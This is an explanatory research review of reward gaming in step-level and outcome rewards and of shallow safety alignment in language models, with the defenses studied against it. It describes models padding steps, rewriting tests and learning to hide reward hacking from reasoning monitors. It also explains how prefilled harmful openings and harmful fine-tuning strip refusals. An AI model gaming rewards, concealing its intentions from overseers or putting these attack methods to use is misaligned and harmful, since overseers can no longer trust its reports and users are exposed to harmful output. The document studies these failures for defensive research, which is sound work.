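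Mathematical reasoning is well suited to continuation experiments because the text so far contains nearly everything that affects the rest of the solution. But Zhang cites work by Matteson showing that feeding the text back into a model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation. Repeating the same continuation experiment several times would show how large this noise is. With agents, a developer may also have to restore websites, files or the memory of other agents, which can be slow or impossible.

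A process reward model predicts from the text how good a step is, without making this comparison. Zhang classifies its scores as proxies for causal credit until somebody checks them against real continuations. A proxy can still be useful for training, but better results don't prove that the scores identify the steps responsible for success.

### Did the comparisons use the same budget?

The computing used for the 160 continuations in the VinePPO example could instead have gone to new attempts at the same problem or at other problems. Averaging over many attempts eventually gives each step the right credit, so a fair test must give the simpler method the same amount of computing. Zhang found no paper that systematically studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between more attempts and better credit. He expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

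Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods. Forty compared their method with one that used a single score for the whole attempt, and 39 tested the effect of removing the new credit component. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget. Another 21 matched them in part, and the question did not apply to the other two.

Even fewer papers, 10 of the 42, repeated the training, including just one of the 15 on reasoning, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers aren't a random sample of the field, but these gaps make it hard to tell whether a small published gain comes from better credit assignment, extra computing or a lucky run.

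### How a model can game step scores

When a program checks the final answer, a model cannot improve its score with confident wording. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned model that scores each step brings back the opacity and gameability that such checks had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in the judge without reasoning any better.

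Some exploits work even if the judge is right about every step. If each correct line earns a point, a model can collect points by adding true but useless lines, such as restating the problem, converting 180 km into metres and back, or checking that 60 is an even number. Under Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, a harmless restatement counts as correct because it contains no mistake and can still lead to the solution. Their step-by-step search stopped after 15 steps, which limited the amount of padding. Lightman and colleagues let people label a technically valid but unhelpful step as neutral, though a developer still has to decide how many points a neutral step earns.

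Penalties can have the opposite effect and make a model stop too soon. Suppose a wrong step costs 1 point, a correct step earns nothing, and a right final answer earns 0.5. If the model has a 60% chance of getting the last step right, its expected reward for trying is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

Stopping before the last step earns 0, so training favours leaving the solution unfinished. Raising the reward for a right answer to 1 makes attempting the last step worth +0.2, which removes the incentive to stop early.

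Other exploits depend on how much the judge can see. A judge that reads only the line "9 + 4 = 13" will approve the addition, even if the 4 came from a mistake one line earlier. A model can therefore get good scores for a series of such lines by putting one false assumption where the judge doesn't look. Showing the judge all the earlier text solves this problem, but the judge still can't see later steps, so it may penalize a false start that the model would have corrected. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues' labels count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even one that repairs the mistake.

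*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with programs that check each operation against its declared input and output types. These checks need no human labels, and confident wording can't influence them. But a type check alone would accept 180 km divided by 90 km/h as a way to get a time, even though the speed in the problem is 60 km/h. It would also accept any number of valid but useless operations.

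### Adding up the steps or taking the worst

The way step scores are combined determines which of these exploits pay. Most methods add them up. PURE, which Jie Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the lowest score instead. According to Zhang, it defines the value of a point in the solution as

V = E[ min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T) ]

where the r's are the scores of the steps still to come. The table compares this with the sum and with the product that Lightman and colleagues used for ranking, for four invented solutions.

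| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, four steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| One mistake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| The same mistake with six padding steps | nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| One safe step, then stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

With the sum, the padded solution gets more than twice the reward of the sound one, despite its mistake. The minimum stops a model from offsetting a mistake with good steps, since adding steps can't raise it. Zhang reports that Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis also predicts less over-optimisation of the judge.

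But the minimum gives a single safe step the same reward as a complete solution, and the product gives the single step a higher reward. Both therefore need a separate reward for reaching the right answer. The minimum is also sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrongly marked step. One such error hardly changes the sum, but it gives the whole solution a low score under the minimum. A developer who switches to the minimum to prevent padding therefore needs a more accurate judge.

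### Outcome rewards can be gamed too

Outcome rewards have the opposite problem, since they ignore the steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a careful derivation gets the same score as a correct guess with an invented justification. Guessing is often easier, so training can favour it. In programming tasks, the reward usually depends on tests, and a model may be able to earn it by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program.

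These failures matter less if the developer only needs the answer. A guessed number that matches the known answer is still right, whereas a model trained to score well with a faulty step judge may produce both wrong answers and wrong reasoning. This favours a final-answer check as the main reward wherever a reliable one exists. Jia and colleagues add support by proving that, under their assumptions, step scores don't greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The case for a final-answer check is weaker when people rely on the reasoning itself, as when a student learns from a worked solution or a developer looks for signs of cheating.

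For that second use, developers have a strong reason to leave the reasoning out of the reward. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using one language model to read another's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. With light optimisation, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents. But the blogger thezvi reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that under enough optimisation pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions.

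### Training on the reasoning at Google

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run was small and not part of any production model.

During training, features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, but words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, which on its own would suggest less cheating. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

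If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On this rough estimate, the number of hacks the model didn't mention rose fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in telltale words therefore exaggerates the decline in open hacking and gives a false impression of the total number of hacks.

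Google also found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs.

A calculation shows why a penalty on text can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, because it often fails. The penalty subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

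| What the model does | Reward before the penalty | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than a shortcut the model mentions, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the most. A larger penalty wouldn't change this. Training can make the penalized words less likely without changing the behaviour that earns the reward, and the model loses no reward as long as it can take the shortcut without writing about it. If it had to write out the plan to carry it out, the penalty would be more likely to discourage the shortcut itself.

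A penalty on insults targets the conduct itself, because the words are what the developer wants to prevent. But when the words only report the conduct, as when a model's reasoning describes a shortcut, penalising exactly the right tokens may remove the report and leave the conduct in place. To discourage shortcuts, the developer has to penalise the shortcut in the solution, for example by checking whether a program passes tests that the model hasn't seen. The model may then learn to evade that check as well, but its reasoning remains more useful as independent evidence if no reward or penalty depends on its content.

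## Why does safety training often change only the first few tokens?

Safety training can teach a model the opening words of a refusal while barely changing what it would write after a different opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) documented this in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B by comparing each pretrained base model with its safety-trained version.

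Researchers gave models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma. Neither base model had any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text, in which people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

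Qi and colleagues also ran harmful answers through the base and safety-trained versions of each model and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at every position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the safety-trained model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. When they supplied 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

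The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only the first few. If the first token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest has a probability of 0.9 once that token is there, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. Training seems to have made the answer very unlikely, but anyone who supplies the first token will still get the rest with a probability of 0.9.

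Fine-tuning can also remove the protection at the start of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest on the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most.

Other models had the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful opening of 25 tokens lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening.

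### Shallow and superficial

Qi and colleagues relate their finding to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of support for it: a thousand examples can teach a pretrained model to follow instructions well, fine-tuning can work with less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the model has, and a careful prompt is sometimes enough without fine-tuning.

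Critics reply that fine-tuning changes more than format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), training on only 100 examples corrected most of the models' style errors, but their answers to math questions then looked right and were still wrong. Their reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment, but that reasoning and the use of context also matter.

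The dispute is partly about the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it through the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on a task T when the program can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

Adapting a model to a task is superficial if it takes only a short program, when doing the task without the model would take a long one. In experiments, programs of 151 kilobytes got strong results on some tasks. Pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude. On this account, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to access.

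Program length measures how much information a change requires, while shallow alignment concerns where in a reply the change occurs. A short program can change tokens throughout a reply, and a long one can change only the first few. The instruction "Answer in French" takes 16 bytes and changes nearly every token. Choosing well between "I cannot" and "Sure" requires a lot of knowledge about which requests are dangerous, but the choice changes only the opening. So even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't explain why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply.

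### Why later tokens may learn little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose a cause. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it, so the later tokens have little to teach. They call the tendency to continue a text as it began autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, they assume that for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They then prove that, at the start of training,

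‖∇π(· | request, first t tokens)‖ < C √(2ε) for all t > t_c

The left side measures how strongly the predictions at a late position respond to changes in the parameters. C is an upper limit on how strongly the network's logits respond to such changes. The gradient shrinks as the base model approaches certainty.

The ordinary loss pushes a token's logit up by 1 minus the token's probability, so less likely tokens get a stronger push. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its answer, and gives "that" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot help with". Both tokens have a weight of 1, but the push is 0.95 for "I" and 0.02 for "that", a 47.5-fold difference.

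Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, Lyu and colleagues found that the base models' probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. They call this a soft version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high when many wordings would be acceptable. But the bound is uninformative at that level, because it equals C when ε is 0.5, and the gradient can never exceed half of C whatever the probabilities are. The bound restricts the gradient only when the probabilities exceed 0.875.

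The difference matters because a refusal has many more later tokens than opening ones. Take a refusal with five opening tokens at a probability of 0.05 each, followed by 95 others:

| Probability of each later token | Push on each later token | Sum over 95 later tokens | Sum over five opening tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.5 | 4.75 |

In the second row, the later tokens together get ten times as much push as the opening. Predictability explains why the model learns less from each later token, but at the measured probabilities it can't by itself explain why the training hardly affects later positions. Lyu and colleagues extend their result to repeated training steps, but only by limiting the learning rate so that the parameters can't move far, which assumes part of the conclusion.

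Qi and colleagues' explanation accounts for much of the remaining effect. In a normal training example, the later tokens of a refusal follow its beginning. Even if a model learns a lot from those later tokens, it learns only to continue refusing, not to abandon a harmful answer it has started. People don't naturally write examples that begin to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of a model's replies begin with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that training could correct. DPO does include harmful answers when they are the rejected replies, but the predictable tokens in those answers also get only small updates.

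*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) explains this effect for training on a score, without assuming that the text is predictable. The gradient at a position equals the covariance between the expected harm and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. If the rude reply about the train has already reached "idiot", its score is −1 whatever comes next. Every later token then has an advantage of 0, so training doesn't push its probability up or down on average, even if that probability is 0.5. A judge that gave a better score for breaking off and apologising would restore the signal, provided the model sometimes did so.

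### Is the learning incomplete?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients at later positions, but they explain the weakness differently. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, while early tokens influence everything after them. This explanation is less convincing than one based on what the base model already predicts, because pretraining has the same structure and models still learn to predict text thousands of tokens into a document.

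Bach and colleagues provide weak evidence that safety training stopped too soon. They counted base-favoured tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model, and found more after harmful openings than in harmless contexts (about 45 versus 30 at the first positions, and 35 versus 25 later). But some tokens must be base-favoured whenever the two models' predictions differ, because each model's probabilities sum to 1. Most of the tokens they counted were also punctuation, formatting and common words, and the two models came from slightly different Llama versions.

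One intervention exaggerates what alignment changed by lowering the logit of each token that the base model favours more than the aligned model does, in proportion to the gap between them, while the aligned model writes. This reduced harmful completions of a four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most other tests. The researchers then trained the effect into the model by penalising the 100 tokens the base model most favoured relative to the aligned model, and by using a teacher that exaggerates the aligned model's preferences. With stronger harmful openings, harmful completions fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

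Under each of the competing explanations, supervising every token doesn't ensure that the model learns much from each one. Supervised refusal training already has the finest possible grain, with a weight of 1 on every token, but what the model learns also depends on how well it already predicted the token and on the text that came before. A model can learn to stop halfway through a harmful answer only if its training includes text in which stopping halfway is the right continuation.

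### Practising recovery from a bad start

Qi and colleagues did this with recovery training. They took a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and minimised

−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)

The harmful tokens were only context, with no loss on them. Their number, k, was 0 half the time, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. A refusal is very improbable just after a harmful passage, so its first words produce large gradients in the context where the model needs them.

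The researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 256 such examples, mixed with its own answers to ordinary requests. The rate of harmful completions after 40 supplied tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Recovery training also lowered the success rate of automatically optimised prompts, an attack absent from the training data, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

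Lyu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer or only at the start. They placed harmful passages at the beginning of an answer or partway through a refusal, and compared three methods of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat. The third method inserted a harmful passage at 32 random places in a refusal and trained on the place where the model was most inclined to continue the passage. Both kinds of recovery training used 50-token passages. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

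| Training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst place | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from a bad start lowered the rate for short passages inside a refusal from 76.6% to 18.4%, so Lyu and colleagues are too harsh in saying that this recovery transfers poorly to such passages. Still, the protection was clearly strongest in the position used in training, and it weakened when the passage was longer than the training passages.

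Zhang and colleagues tested models much further into the answer. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Further training was more damaging, as 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

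Recovery training teaches the model more than a fixed refusal at the start, because the model can also stop at positions where it never practised stopping. But a disposition against causing harm shouldn't depend so much on where the harmful text appears, or disappear after a few steps of training on harmless data. A habit of refusing that has spread to more positions explains the results better than a robust value does.

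### Holding tokens in place during fine-tuning

If the opening carries most of the protection, a developer can try to preserve the opening when a customer fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that the weight on each token's ordinary gradient becomes

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ log(π_aligned(yₜ)/π(yₜ)) )

with both probabilities conditional on the earlier text. Here π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and σ is the logistic function. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more probable than the old one did. A larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

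Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.05. With βₜ at 2, the token's weight has fallen to 0.08, so further training hardly raises the probability. With βₜ at 0.1, the weight is still 0.92. The constraint is strict on the opening and leaves the rest of the answer almost free to change.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the safety-trained Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the constraint and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on harmless chat summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the constrained model's summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, the constraint lowered the model's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

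*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that protects particular tokens rather than particular positions. PACT constrains the 50 tokens whose probability in safe answers to harmful questions increases most, on average, from the base model to the safety-trained model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and the comma, none of which names a moral concept.

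Raising the logits of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B lowered its share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens had no such effect. This resembles Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings. The test didn't include harmless requests, which the altered model may also have refused. Blocking all 50 tokens raised the share of harmful answers only from 33.5% to 41.5%. The model could usually answer safely without these tokens, so although they are effective at producing refusals, its safety can't depend on them alone.

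During fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens at every position of the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and retested Qi and colleagues' constraint for comparison.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmful answers after mathematics | After sentiment task | After news task |
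|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Constraint on opening positions | 56.0% | 80.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 20.5% | 13.5% |

Constraining the first few tokens was much less effective in the new test than in the original experiments, and it prevented the model from learning mathematics. The new test used 500 harmful examples instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference.

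PACT did much better, but restricting the penalty to a few tokens contributed little. On the news task, 73.0% of answers were harmful with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, and 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the 50 tokens. Weighting the tokens by importance lowered the rate to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference predictions. The original model's predictions become less safe after it reads a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, so the researchers mixed in predictions it made without seeing the request.

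Both constraints preserve refusals that the model had already learned, but neither deepens a value. They work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies them, so they suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers but offer no protection once someone else has the weights.

### Asking again in the middle of an answer

A model may still be able to detect that an answer is harmful while writing it. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in Any-Depth Alignment, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chat models read a short marker before each of their turns, and safety training has repeatedly paired that marker with the choice between refusing and answering. The method inserts the marker again during an answer, for example after every 100 tokens, and the model writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the method stops the original answer. Otherwise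 it discards the branch and continues the answer.

A second version applies a linear classifier to the network's internal activity at the inserted marker, so it doesn't have to wait for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, on two of the four sets of requests.

| Method | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HEx-PHI |
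|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Marker, then the model's own refusal | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Marker, then the classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The classifier also stayed effective under fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. After training on harmful answers, it stopped about 90%. It flagged only 0.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

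However, recognising harm doesn't make a model stop. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the classifier caught nearly all harmful answers, but the inserted marker produced refusals much less reliably. The version that relies on the model's own refusals gives better evidence that the model has a disposition to refuse that it can act on at any depth. Even in that version, the model finishes the harmful answer unless a program keeps interrupting it.

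The method therefore allows safety judgements at more positions but doesn't make the model itself more likely to stop. It can also let some harmful text through before the next check. This may be good enough for an operator who controls the server, and the checks take little computing time because the program can reuse computation already done for the answer.

### Moving the decision into the open

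*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) exploits the shallowness of safety training. If the first part of a response determines the rest, a developer can train the model to use that part for an explicit decision. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then writes the reply. This is meant to resist harmful requests spread over several innocent-looking turns.

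The model writes its decision as text, so a simple rule can check it. The researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so the model gets a reward of 1 if its final decision is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. They also tried having another model judge the reply.

With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe replies over five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. The new format alone, without training, raised it to only 66.3% in Llama and 71.8% in Qwen. Some of the gain in safety came from refusing more readily, since the trained models also refused more harmless requests. On one set designed to provoke needless refusals, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen, and on another it exceeded 50% in both.

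In another version, Ma and colleagues trained the model only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. The replies still became safer, although needless refusals rose moderately. Changing a short span can change everything after it, so supervising every token is unnecessary as well as insufficient.

Removing the decision line from the format while keeping the assessment did more damage than any other change tested. Without that line, the model did worse than the original Llama on conversations written by human attackers. Bach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that reasoning about safety is not enough to prevent harmful answers. After harmful openings, their original Qwen3 model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of 384 answers, and 136 of those were still harmful. After their additional training, 231 answers contained such reasoning, and 35 of those were harmful.

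An explicit assessment is closer to a value than a fixed refusal phrase, since the model has to evaluate what the user is trying to achieve. But when Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision, they could make replies safer or less safe. The decision line is therefore still a point from which the rest of the answer can be controlled, although they say their design removes the single weak point of shallow alignment. Training reduced the replies' dependence on the label but didn't eliminate it. The tests also replayed fixed conversations, so they didn't measure how the model would fare against attackers who adapt to it.

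A KL curve also cannot establish whether the model has a deeper value. In ShallowDefend, the difference between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training through reasoning, reports high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts, and treats the sustained difference as evidence of deep alignment. But a model that repeated "I cannot" in every sentence could also produce this pattern. Tests that remove refusals and then examine other choices are more informative. In one such test, models with early reflections kept their lead on moral dilemmas.
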